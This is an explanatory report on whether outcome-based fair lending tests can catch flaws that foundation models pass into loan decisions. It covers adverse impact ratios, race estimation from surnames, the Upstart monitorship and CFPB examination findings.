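# Can outcome testing of lending decisions catch flaws inherited from general-purpose AI models?

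## How lenders test outcomes, and how a base model's flaw can reach a loan decision

Fair lending testing checks whether a lender's decisions disadvantage people based on characteristics protected by law. In the United States, these protections come mainly from two laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all types of credit and prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, age and income from public assistance, among other characteristics. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans and also prohibits discrimination based on disability and family status. People who share one of these characteristics form a protected group.

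Lenders have long relied on statistical models, and the usual tests were developed for them. The lender compares the finished system's decisions between groups and looks for a better system if the gap is large. Such a use-level test doesn't require knowing how the model was built. This matters more now than when lenders built models only from their own loan records, because they also work with base models (or foundation models), general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT, which one company trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own uses. A flaw in a base model can affect loan decisions at a lender that never saw the training data. Whether the usual tests would catch the flaw depends on what they measure and where in the lending process the base model is used.

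### What the law asks of a model

American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic or a close stand-in for it. A lender that puts race into a scoring model commits it, and so does one that puts in a variable working as a proxy for race, whether or not anyone meant harm, as Relman Colfax explained in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021). (The law firm wrote as independent monitor of Upstart, an online lending platform.)

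Lenders look for disparate treatment mainly by reviewing a model's inputs. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how this works in practice. One former regulator described institutions that keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and bar the red ones from any model. A language model that reads a whole application has no such list to review, because it takes in the applicant's name, address and phrasing together. The natural substitute is a paired-application test, in which the tester submits applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions.

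Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face, and the analysis has three steps. The first is to determine whether the model disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. If it does, the second is to determine whether the model serves a legitimate business need. If it does, the third is to determine whether another model or practice would serve the same need with a smaller gap. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative, or LDA, and if a workable one exists, the lender may not lawfully keep the original. Credit models rarely fail the second step. In the next full report of the series, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax wrote that a model often meets the test of business need if it predicts something relevant, such as default. Finding a gap is therefore only the start of an inquiry, and the firm added that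 in its experience credit models quite commonly show a meaningful gap for at least one group.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its ECOA regulation in 2026, though courts have consistently found that the statute itself covers it.

In the first step, the tester does not adjust for income, debt or credit score, which surprises people who come to it from statistics. Relman Colfax defends this by arguing that a credit score may itself be the source of the gap, and that another score might predict as well while harming fewer people. Adjusting for the score would assume that no such alternative exists. But without adjustment, the gap combines real differences in applicants' finances, the lender's choice of variables and any fault inherited from a base model. Most lenders would have a gap of some size even before they bought access to a base model.

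Fair lending law binds institutions that furnish credit directly, but Black and colleagues note that it leaves out vendors of credit scores. A company that trains a base model and sells access to it would also seem not to be covered, which leaves the lender with the duty to test for the model's flaws.

### Measuring the gap

For decisions with two outcomes, approve or deny, the standard measure is the adverse impact ratio (AIR):

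AIR = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

A value of 1 means equal approval rates, and lower values mean a larger disadvantage. For outcomes on a scale, such as interest rates or risk scores, testers use the standardised mean difference (SMD), the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. If one group pays 18% on average and the other 17%, and the standard deviation is five percentage points, the SMD is 0.2.

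The oldest rule of thumb for when a gap is large enough to act on comes from hiring. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the comparison group's, an AIR under 0.80, as a warning sign. Relman Colfax used a stricter AIR threshold of 0.90 for credit, together with an SMD of 0.30 for prices and scores, and reported that many financial institutions use the same thresholds internally. It argued that a stricter standard is practical for fully automated models because a modeller can repeatedly alter the model and measure the effect on accuracy and the gap, which is hard to do with a job interview.

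A threshold also keeps small adverse changes from blocking large improvements. Relman Colfax gives the hypothetical case of an alternative model that raises the AIR for Black applicants from 68% to 88% but lowers the AIR for women from 99% to 98%. If every adverse change counted, the drop for women could rule out the alternative. With a threshold of 90%, the alternative remains available because the AIR for women is still above the threshold.

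None of these numbers is binding on lenders. Practitioners told Black and colleagues that regulators had given no firm guidance, and one said that no two institutions seemed to test in quite the same way. Some compare a model's predictions with each group's historical default rate and treat a match as sufficient justification. Courts also disagree about whether a plaintiff must show that a gap is large, or only that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

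Chance is the other half of the matter. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 60% of the comparison group and 52% of the protected group. The AIR is 0.52 ÷ 0.60, or 0.87, which clears the four-fifths line and falls short of the 0.90 line. To ask whether luck could explain the gap, the tester computes

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, p is the rate for everyone together (here 56%) and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The bottom line of the fraction comes to about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap of eight points gives a z of about 3.6. The convention is to take anything above two seriously. With 100 applicants in each group, the same approval rates give the same AIR, but z drops to about 1.1 and the gap passes as noise.

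| Comparison group | Protected group | AIR | z | Above the two-standard-deviation line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 3.6 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.87 | 1.6 | No |
| 100 | 100 | 0.87 | 1.1 | No |

The middle row shows the difficulty for real lenders, because protected groups are often the smaller ones and a large comparison group does little to make up for that. With equal groups, a gap of this size needs roughly 310 applicants in each to reach the threshold. A small credit union may not see that many in a year, and a large bank may not either if it is piloting a new tool on part of its business. A base model's flaw may also affect only some applicants, such as those who submit a particular kind of payslip, which makes the relevant numbers smaller still.

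### Estimating race from a name and an address

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the lender knows who belongs to which group. For mortgages it usually does, because a separate statute requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race. For most other credit, the rules generally bar lenders from asking. They estimate it, and the industry standard is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the census record of who bears a surname with the racial make-up of a neighbourhood. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

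P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ (the same product summed over all races)

If 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood holds three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the estimated probability that an applicant with that name and address is Black is (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or two-thirds. Some testers then assign each applicant to a single group if the probability passes a cut-off such as 80%. In the Upstart work, Relman Colfax instead divided each applicant among the groups in proportion to the probabilities, so an applicant with even odds of being Black or white counted as half an applicant in each group. It inferred sex from first names and took age from the date of birth. It ran no test for Native American or multiracial applicants, because BISG cannot estimate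 those groups reliably enough.

BISG is tolerably accurate for populations but less accurate for individuals. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival technique, reports that BISG has an error rate of 15.1% on Florida voter records. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), part of the problem is that the census undercounts minorities and omits many of their rarer surnames, so the errors are correlated with race. In tests on voter files in *ℓBISG* (2026), adding first names cut the average bias for Black registrants from 2.3 to 0.8 percentage points in Florida and from 2.6 to 1.4 in North Carolina, but made the estimates less accurate for one other group in Florida and two in North Carolina.

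Mislabelling applicants' race mixes the groups, which makes the measured gap in approval rates smaller than the true gap. Suppose the applicants whom BISG labels Black are in fact 80% Black and 20% white, and those it labels white are 95% white and 5% Black. If the true approval rates are 52% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, the tester will measure 53.6% and 59.6%. The AIR rises from 0.87 to just under 0.90, so if the threshold is 0.90, the lender can argue that the result rounds up to it.

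The shrinkage is larger in real data. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of small-business loan applications on the online marketplace Lendio. That analysis found an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points using the common weighting method with BISG, and 2.3 points using a benchmark drawn from photographs. Shrinking the gap in the worked example by the same proportion would raise the AIR to about 0.92, past the threshold. The paper's own test, which was partly simulated and used 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, found a typical error of 10.6 percentage points in the Black–white AIR under the weighting method, which is more than the distance between the 0.80 and 0.90 lines.

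BISG's errors can also make the measured gap larger than the true one when the people it mislabels as Black live in poorer places and are refused more often. Xin and colleagues review two mortgage studies in which regressions on BISG-estimated race tended to overstate disparities. An auditor who finds a gap using estimated race therefore cannot be sure whether the true gap is larger or smaller.

Fisher and colleagues reduced the Los Angeles error to 2.2 points with an estimator that uses surnames without addresses. This estimator requires surname to be unrelated to approval among applicants of the same race. That is plausible for a conventional scoring model, which isn't given the name, but less so for a language model that reads the full application, because the name itself may affect its output. First names may also affect it, and BISG doesn't use them.

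### From base model to loan decision

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines foundation models as large neural networks that developers train on massive and diverse data and then adapt to particular tasks, and it observes that problems arise at different stages of this process. To adapt a model, a lender may write a prompt, fine-tune the model on its own examples, wrap it in fixed rules, or train a second, smaller model on its outputs. Often a software vendor adapts the model and sells the result to the lender, which puts two companies between the base model's training data and the applicant.

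The finished tool can enter a loan decision at several points. The base model may read the application and answer "approve" or "deny". It may extract an income figure from a bank statement for a conventional scoring model to use. It may give that scoring model something closer to a judgement, such as a rating of how stable a business sounds from its description. Or it may write advice for a loan officer, who decides. The same fault looks different at each point. Someone can check a misread income against the bank statement, but a stability rating has no right answer to check against. A biased recommendation does harm only to the extent that the officer follows it.

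Lenders appear to rarely hand the decision to a base model. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, write that language models are not standard as standalone credit risk models and have typically performed worse than established methods on tabular data. The comparisons they cite date from 2024 and 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. They consider hybrids more promising, where a language model extracts features from text for a conventional model to use. Forrester's *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending* describes generative AI that advises loan officers by drafting credit memos with financial analysis and a recommendation, while most institutions remain cautious about letting customers use such tools.

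The broadest survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), with 352 financial firms among its 628 respondents. Of these firms, 63% build internal workflows on external foundation models, and 54% use AI for credit risk modelling at pilot stage or beyond. Multiplying these figures would not give the share of firms that model credit risk with a base model, because the 63% includes customer support, programming and office automation, while the 54% includes AI of every kind, much of it presumably conventional machine learning that lenders train on their own loans. The 54% is therefore at best an upper limit on that share.

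There is less data on lenders alone. The Credit Union Connection reported in August 2025 on a survey of 106 US lenders, in which 67% said they had carried out a generative AI strategy or would do so by 2026. Zest AI, which sells lending software, commissioned the survey, and "strategy" is a vague term.

British regulators are tracking the same trend. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that foundation models made up 17% of AI use cases. In its 2026 reply to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank listed credit risk assessment among the "edge cases" into which adoption is moving. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) is a news report on the survey's next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*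 (2026). The 53% covers bought-in AI of any type, not only base models. A Chinese account, 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that only 24% of firms said they knew those third-party systems in depth and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. These results were self-reported by about 100 firms.

The surveys suggest that financial firms commonly use base models, and that some use them close to credit decisions. Nobody has published a good count of how many loans involve them.

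Nearly all experience with fair lending tests comes from older models that lenders trained on their own loan records. Those lenders have the data, know the inputs, and can remove an input and retrain the model, whereas a lender using a base model typically has only a contract and an interface. Lessons from the older cases carry over to tests that use only lending decisions, but need more care where the remedy involved rebuilding the model.

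### Five kinds of inherited flaw

The simplest flaw to test for is one that already produces a gap in approvals between groups. For example, a base model might misread payslips from small employers and tend to understate the income on them. If Black applicants at a given lender more often work for such employers, their approval rate will fall further than that of other applicants. With enough applicants and a decent estimate of race, the lender's test will show a lower AIR.

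A gap may also have no effect until the applicants or the setting change. The same lender might test its payslip reader on customers in one state, find no problems, and then expand to an area where many people submit documents in Spanish. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is tested and those in which it is later used. The original test was accurate for the customers it covered, but it won't reveal errors affecting the new applicants unless the lender runs it again on their documents.

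A group association is harder to classify when it exists inside the model but never shows in its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann gave language models mortgage applications that differed only in names typical of Black or white Americans. Approval rates were equal, but the internal representation, meaning the numbers a model computes between input and output, differed by race, and decisions changed when the researchers amplified the difference. Whether this is a flaw is debatable. No applicant in the test lost a loan over it, but a new prompt or a round of fine-tuning might cause the association to affect decisions, and an outcome test run beforehand would not have detected it.

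The AIR also misses errors that affect every group at the same rate. Suppose a flaw in the base model leads the lender to wrongly reject one in ten of the applicants it would otherwise have approved, regardless of group. Approval rates in the worked example fall from 60% and 52% to 54% and 46.8%, and the AIR stays the same. This isn't a failure of the test, which is meant to find discrimination. But creditworthy people have been refused loans, and the lender is unlikely to learn this from repayment records, because the people it refused have no loans to repay.

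The last kind is the same error repeated across lenders. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who tries all five has a one in 100,000 chance of being refused by every one. If all five rely on one base model that makes the same mistakes about the same people, the chance is one in ten. Each lender's approval rates and AIR can be identical in both situations, so no test at a single lender could distinguish them. The second situation could arise because many financial firms share suppliers. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 76% of firms use OpenAI's models and 57% use Google's, though these figures cover use for any purpose and many firms use more than one supplier.

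One fault can belong to more than one of these kinds. The payslip reader could produce a visible gap at one lender, no gap at another whose applicants mostly work for large companies, and a repeated error for anyone who applied to several lenders.

### Detecting a flaw, tracing it and removing it

Catching a flaw can mean detecting it, tracing its source or stopping the harm, but outcome tests are sometimes praised or dismissed as if these were the same. A lender may detect that something is wrong without knowing where it came from, and may stop the harm without ever finding out.

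The lender with an AIR of 0.87 might use a base model to read incomes from bank statements and its own model to score applicants. The AIR would be the same whether the gap came from the base model, the scoring model or real differences in the groups' finances. To trace the gap, the lender could have staff enter the same applicants' incomes by hand, then score the applicants again. If the protected group's approval rate rose from 52% to 57% and the other group's stayed at 60%, the reading step would account for five of the eight percentage points. The lender could then run the documents through the same base model with a new prompt, and through a different base model with the old prompt, to help show whether its own adaptation or the supplier's model caused the problem.

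This kind of tracing works by swapping parts of the process, so it can't be used when the base model reads the whole application and returns a decision, with no intermediate income figure to correct. Only those with access to the model's weights can look inside it, and even they may not find the source of a flaw. Tripathy and Buckmann had that access and applied sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal numbers into features that people can interpret, but they could not attribute the racial difference to particular features.

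To remove the flaw from its decisions, the lender in the example could go back to typing in incomes by hand, without ever learning why the base model misread them. It could also change supplier, or add a rule that sends doubtful documents to a person. Any of these may satisfy the law, which covers the lender's decisions. But the flaw would remain in the base model for every other lender that uses it, and only the company that trained the model can fix it there. When that company releases a new version, the lender has to test again, because the update may have fixed the old flaw or introduced another.

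## The Upstart monitorship: one company's model tested across many lenders

Between 2020 and 2024, outside experts tested the lending model of Upstart, an online platform that assesses loan applicants for many banks. Upstart trained the model on its own borrowers' repayment records using conventional machine learning, without a base model. The case is still relevant to base models because many lenders relied on one supplier's model. It is also one of the few publicly documented cases in which an outsider measured a gap in a working credit model and then searched for a replacement.

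### How the testing came about

Upstart opened its platform in 2014 and used applicants' education alongside their credit records, partly to serve people with short credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using education data could penalise graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the group found that borrowing cost more for a sample graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than for one from New York University. Upstart disputed the findings. Democratic senators then wrote to the company with their own concerns, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, joined the centre in pressing Upstart for information.

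Before any outside testing began, Upstart switched its model from grouping colleges by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students to grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority racial group, so that on average these colleges ranked level with the rest. Relman Colfax's later tests did not measure the effect of these changes, so nobody outside Upstart knows whether the original education data had widened the gap.

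The three parties appointed the law firm as monitor in December 2020. Upstart took part voluntarily and paid up to $1.75 million for the work. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, and the two advocacy groups promised not to sue over the platform in the meantime. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and sue, but they could not ask a court to enforce it. The agreement also barred the monitor from publishing the model's results on any specific test, so the public reports give no actual AIR for Black applicants.

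The CFPB had issued Upstart "no-action letters" in 2017 and 2020, which protected the company from fair lending charges over its algorithm while it reported its own test results to the agency. According to National Mortgage News, the CFPB wrote in 2019 that tests had shown no disparities requiring further analysis. The monitor found one two years later, while the second letter was still in force. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the model and its applicants had changed by then.

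### One model, different gaps

An applicant on Upstart's platform first had to meet at least one bank's minimum requirements, such as a credit score. The model then predicted how likely the applicant was to default or to repay early, and a pricing engine turned those predictions into an interest rate. Upstart compared this rate with each bank's maximum and declined the applicant if the rate was above all of them.

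The same predictions could therefore produce different gaps at different banks. Suppose the model leads to rates of 36% or less for 90% of the comparison group and 84% of the protected group, and that 60% of the comparison group and 48% of the protected group get rates of 25% or less. A bank that lends at up to 36% has an AIR of 0.93, while a bank that stops at 25% has an AIR of 0.80. Only the second bank would have reason to investigate its approvals. Relman Colfax wrote more generally in its second report that a low maximum rate tends to push a gap into approvals, while a high one tends to push it into prices.

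For its own approval test, the monitor used the limits of one bank that handled a large share of Upstart's loans and had the highest maximum rate. Stricter banks may well have had larger approval gaps. The monitor gave every application the same loan amount and term so that differences in what people requested would not affect the result. It also left out applicants whom no bank would have considered, so any gap came from Upstart's process and not from the banks' entry requirements.

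The monitor's thresholds were 0.90 for the AIR and 0.30 for the SMD. Only Black applicants had a statistically significant gap beyond them, and only in approvals. Their AIR was below 0.90 in early 2021, the third quarter of 2021 and early 2022. Women had a smaller disadvantage that stayed within the threshold. Hispanic applicants had a favourable ratio in early 2021 and a mildly unfavourable one a year later, so a single test would have missed the change.

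The monitor could also trace the gap to a stage of the lending process. In data from the third quarter of 2021, the SMD for Black applicants was already above 0.30 in the model's raw risk scores, before Upstart set any prices, so at least part of the gap came from the model itself. A bank that received only a rate or a decision could not have done this without Upstart's help. The stakes were high because Upstart's partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, according to the CFPB.

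### Looking for stand-ins for race, sex and age

The monitor separately checked whether any of the model's inputs worked as a proxy for a protected characteristic. It trained simpler models to predict each borrower's race, sex or age from Upstart's variables, and compared their predictions with guesses based only on each group's share of borrowers. It scored both using the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of people labeled as members of a group who actually belong to it with the share of the group's members who are correctly labeled.

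| Characteristic | Guessing from group shares | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax judged the gains for race and sex too small to matter. That threshold is a matter of judgement, and the linear model did improve on guessing by a tenth of a point for sex. No single variable strongly predicted race or sex. Age was easier to predict, which is unsurprising because many credit variables measure time, such as how long someone has held an account.

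To find out whether these variables were useful only because they revealed age, the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers. Removing the variables still affected accuracy, so their usefulness didn't come only from showing whether a borrower was under 62. The monitor nevertheless advised Upstart to cap variables such as graduation year at a lower number of years, so that the model could distinguish less between older applicants, and Upstart did so.

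These tests covered the model's input variables, but a machine-learning model also combines its inputs into new variables. Suppose half the people in each of two groups rent their homes and half hold a store card, but in one group the renters hold the cards and in the other the homeowners do. Neither fact alone is enough to tell which group someone belongs to, but the two together are. The monitor could not examine the combinations that Upstart's model formed, so it said it could not rule out proxies. The random forest result offers some reassurance, because this type of model can also combine variables and it still predicted race poorly. But the race labels were estimated from names and addresses, and errors in them would have hidden part of any link between the variables and race.

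A lender would get less from this method with a base model that reads whole applications, because almost all the relevant combining of information would happen inside the model. The lender could still train a second model to guess race from the full text, but that model would often succeed because the text includes a name and an address. Its success would show that the base model had access to information about race, but not that it had used it.

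### The search for an alternative

Because of the approval gap, the monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative. Its software retrained the model with many subsets of Upstart's variables and adjusted settings, then measured each version's accuracy and gap. The monitor searched on a replica first and planned to confirm promising results in Upstart's own systems. The search covered only the model that predicted risk, not the pricing and approval steps that followed.

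The monitor would recommend an alternative model only if it was not meaningfully less accurate than the existing one and passed the usual checks for a model going into service. The alternative could not create a new significant gap for another protected group or worsen an existing one. For example, the monitor would reject a model that raised the AIR for Black applicants but pushed the AIR for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to below 0.90. An alternative also could not predict risk much less accurately for some groups than for others. The improvement had to be statistically significant, but it did not have to be large.

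In the third report, the monitor called two of the candidates Model 2 and Model 4. It measured their accuracy with Upstart's own error metric, on which a higher number means a less accurate model.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error metric | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
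| Their annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models raised the AIR for Black and Hispanic applicants. Only Model 4 brought every group to 0.90 or above, so Model 2 would presumably have narrowed the gap for Black applicants but left their AIR below 0.90. Relman Colfax concluded that it would likely have recommended Model 2 and rejected Model 4, because Model 4 lost too much accuracy by the firm's standard.

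Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default. Upstart's error metric also covers early repayment, so the lost accuracy may have been mostly in predicting that. Model 4 missed slightly more of the borrowers who would default but wrongly flagged fewer of those who would repay.

The profit estimates may be unreliable because they treat the existing model's predictions as the truth. If that model overestimates someone's risk, a loan to that person counts as a likely loss even if they would have repaid. The monitor found that all three models predicted too many defaults, and that Model 4 did so least. Still, the estimates point to a conflict of interest between a supplier and its customers. Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so either alternative would have raised its direct income, while the banks and investors would have borne any losses. Upstart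 would also have lost income if those losses drove its partners away.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat the case as evidence that developers can find fairer models even with a limited search. They argue that many models can reach the same accuracy by making different mistakes, so a fairer model of equal accuracy should exist unless the developer has already found the one with the smallest gap. But Model 2 was 4.8 points less accurate than the existing model on Upstart's metric. It supports their argument only if that loss is too small to count, and the parties never agreed on whether it was.

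### How much accuracy may an alternative lose?

Neither courts nor regulators had set a figure. Under the official commentary on the ECOA regulation at the time, the test was whether a less harmful practice could "reasonably" serve the need as well. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal housing department declined to adopt that phrase in its 2013 rule under the Fair Housing Act. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists several rules that lenders have made for themselves: accepting a loss of one or two percentage points, accepting anything within the existing model's margin of error, or accepting any model that beats an earlier version. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which Model 2 would presumably fail because it requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for both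 groups.

The monitor based its standard on how much the existing model's own accuracy varied. Upstart measured accuracy by splitting its loan data into equal parts, or folds. It trained the model on all but one fold, measured the error on the fold it had left out, and repeated this until each fold had had its turn. The average of these errors is the model's score, and the uncertainty of that average is its standard error:

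standard error = s ÷ √k

where s is the standard deviation of the errors across folds and k is the number of folds. With five folds, the standard error was 10 points. If Upstart repeated the exercise on similar data, there would be about a 68% chance of an average within 10 points of the first, and a 95% chance of one within 20. The monitor called the narrower range the uncertainty interval and treated any alternative within it as good enough. Its reasoning was that Upstart had put the model into service knowing that its accuracy might vary this much, and so had accepted results in that range.

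Upstart objected that this was the wrong comparison. Upstart tests two models on the same folds and takes the difference between their errors on each fold. Suppose the existing model's errors on five folds are 470, 490, 500, 510 and 530, for an average of 500 and a standard error of 10. An alternative with errors of 475, 495, 505, 515 and 535 averages 505, which is well within the monitor's interval, but it is worse by five points on every fold. Some folds are harder to predict than others for both models, and subtracting one model's error from the other's removes that shared variation.

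Upstart has the stronger argument on whether an alternative is less accurate. A lender can accept random variation around an average of 500 without accepting an average of 505. The monitor's interval also depends on how the test is set up. Upstart normally uses at least 15 folds, which Relman Colfax said would shrink the interval to around 5 points. By the same formula, 30 folds would shrink it to about 4, and Model 2 would no longer qualify. The monitor cautioned that repeated splits of the same data are not independent, which makes the interval too narrow, and it did not prescribe a fixed number of folds for future tests.

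The monitor's stronger point was that a real difference can still be too small to matter. Upstart's method can show that a model is five points worse, but not whether five points would cost anyone much money. But Upstart typically required only a one-point improvement before updating its model, which suggests that it considered small differences valuable.

To see whether such differences last, the monitor trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse than the baseline. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse. The monitor divided these later loans into five parts, and the alternative did better than the baseline on two of them. Much of the baseline's advantage seems to have been specific to the period it was trained on.

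This result is suggestive, but it comes from a single test on one later quarter. The monitor chose which variables to remove using data that ran to early 2021, so information from the test loans leaked into the design of the alternative. That would ordinarily make the alternative look better than it is, although the monitor said the direction of any effect was unclear. The monitor also used one simplified model in place of Upstart's full system, and could test only on loans that Upstart had approved.

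Stephen Hayes, who led the monitor's legal team, said in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) that lenders are fooling themselves if they think half a percentage point on a development metric will determine whether they make a profit. Nat Hoopes of Upstart replied that bank regulators had not indicated that they were comfortable with less accurate predictions of default. Upstart also depends on banks and investors that buy its loans and expect its default predictions to be accurate.

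The disagreement was never resolved. In its final report in March 2024, Relman Colfax warned that if alternatives must match the existing model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and even elaborate testing may become "window-dressing". Upstart refused the uncertainty interval but accepted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold and tests before every model update. It also developed its own technique for reducing gaps, which uses a second model to detect disparities and feed them back into training. Because of the cost, Upstart planned to use this technique for approval gaps only when the AIR fell below 0.80 or the model was overpredicting default for a protected group. The monitor did not verify how well the technique worked.

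The monitor found price gaps for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were below its threshold. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Hoopes nevertheless said the monitor had confirmed that the model did not lead to pricing disparities. He also said Upstart's measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's.

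### The applicants who never got a loan

The accuracy figures on both sides of this dispute were based on people who had received loans. Upstart knew whether they repaid, but it had no repayment records for people it had refused or who had turned down its offer. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

An accuracy test that leaves out refused applicants can hide an existing model's mistakes. Suppose Upstart's model refused 200 members of a group, of whom 150 would have repaid. The data has no repayment records for those 150 people, so the next version of the model cannot learn from them. An alternative model that would have approved them scores no better for it on the test. Relman Colfax acknowledged that wrongful refusals undermine both the existing model and any alternative trained on the same records.

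The approval gap can still be measured, because that requires only the lending decisions. It is harder to judge whether the refusals were mistakes, and how accurate an alternative model would be for the people it newly approves. A lender using a base model would have the same problem, because it could not check a prediction of default for someone who never received a loan. One way to check such predictions would be to approve a small random sample of the applicants the lender would normally refuse, at the risk of losing money on some of them.

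### A model replaced before the tests were finished

The monitor, Relman Colfax, compared Model 2 and Model 4 using applicants from the first quarter of 2021, and published the results in September 2022. By then Upstart had updated its model, so instead of recommending a variation on an outdated version, Relman Colfax recommended that Upstart apply the same methods to its current and future models. The firm also never finished checking Model 2 against its own conditions, and acknowledged in the final report that it had not assessed whether Model 2 predicted risk less accurately for some groups.

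The CFPB had faced a similar problem. Under the 2020 no-action letter, Upstart had to give notice before making significant changes to its model. In April 2022 it told the agency that it planned to add a significant number of new variables, and the CFPB said it needed time to review them. Upstart instead asked to end the arrangement, and the agency did so that June. The company could then change its model without waiting for approval.

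Some of the delay was particular to the monitorship. Relman Colfax wrote that safeguards for Upstart's confidential data made the firm's tests much slower than a company's internal tests would be. But Upstart could remove variables, retrain its model and decide when to update it. A lender using a base model would lack that control, and would depend on the supplier to keep the tested version available long enough to finish the work.

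## The CFPB's examinations and the search for less discriminatory models

Upstart volunteered for outside testing, but many other lenders had to let federal examiners inspect their models, even if no one had complained. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reported what examiners found at credit card and car lenders, before the agency stopped examining for disparate impact. The lenders used scoring models, some built with machine learning. Examiners built alternative models, so their findings help show whether the lenders had overlooked fairer ones. The report does not mention base models, so applying its lessons to them requires inference.

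### What the examiners found

The card lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often than white applicants and charged them higher prices. Scoring models contributed to these gaps in several card products, particularly for Black applicants. The lenders had not searched adequately for less discriminatory alternatives, so the examiners searched themselves, using open-source automated debiasing tools, which adjust a model to narrow the gap between groups. The examiners found alternatives to most of the models they reviewed that appeared to narrow the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well.

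The CFPB keeps examined firms anonymous, and it published no approval ratios, accuracy figures or count of models. It called the new models "potential" alternatives and told the lenders to run their own searches. Where a model produced a gap, the lender had to document the business need that the model served and set a benchmark for that need. It also had to record how each alternative performed against the benchmark and explain its choice of model. The lenders had begun to comply when the CFPB published its report.

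Some of the car lenders' models used more than a thousand inputs, many of them not traditionally used in credit scoring. The lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before putting them into a model. They kept any input that their analysis found contributed to accuracy, however little. They lacked a clear business reason even for the inputs they had identified as most predictive of protected characteristics.

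The car lenders also had trouble explaining their decisions. ECOA requires a lender to give refused applicants specific reasons, and these lenders had not checked that their methods for picking reasons were accurate. Without that check, a lender cannot reliably tell which input led to a refusal, let alone whether the input was already wrong when it reached the model.

### Why a better model can keep an inherited flaw

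The examiners' alternatives for the card lenders used the same credit strategy, machine learning algorithm and "external configuration variables" as the originals. The last phrase probably refers to hyperparameters, the settings modellers choose before training, such as how many decision trees to build. Keeping these fixed makes the comparison more persuasive, because a lender cannot object that the alternative needs a different business plan or unfamiliar technology. The examiners could still change what the model learned from the data, such as how much weight it gives each input.

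A simple example shows how this kind of search would affect a flaw in a base model. A hypothetical lender's model scores small businesses by averaging two inputs, cash flow and a stability rating, each from 0 to 10. A base model produces the stability rating from the owner's description of the business. If the base model rates Black-owned businesses one point too low, their scores are half a point too low.

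A debiasing tool might find that weights of 0.8 on cash flow and 0.2 on the rating predict default equally well. The flaw then lowers Black owners' scores by only 0.2 points, and more of them get loans. The lender has found a less discriminatory alternative, but the base model still produces the same faulty ratings.

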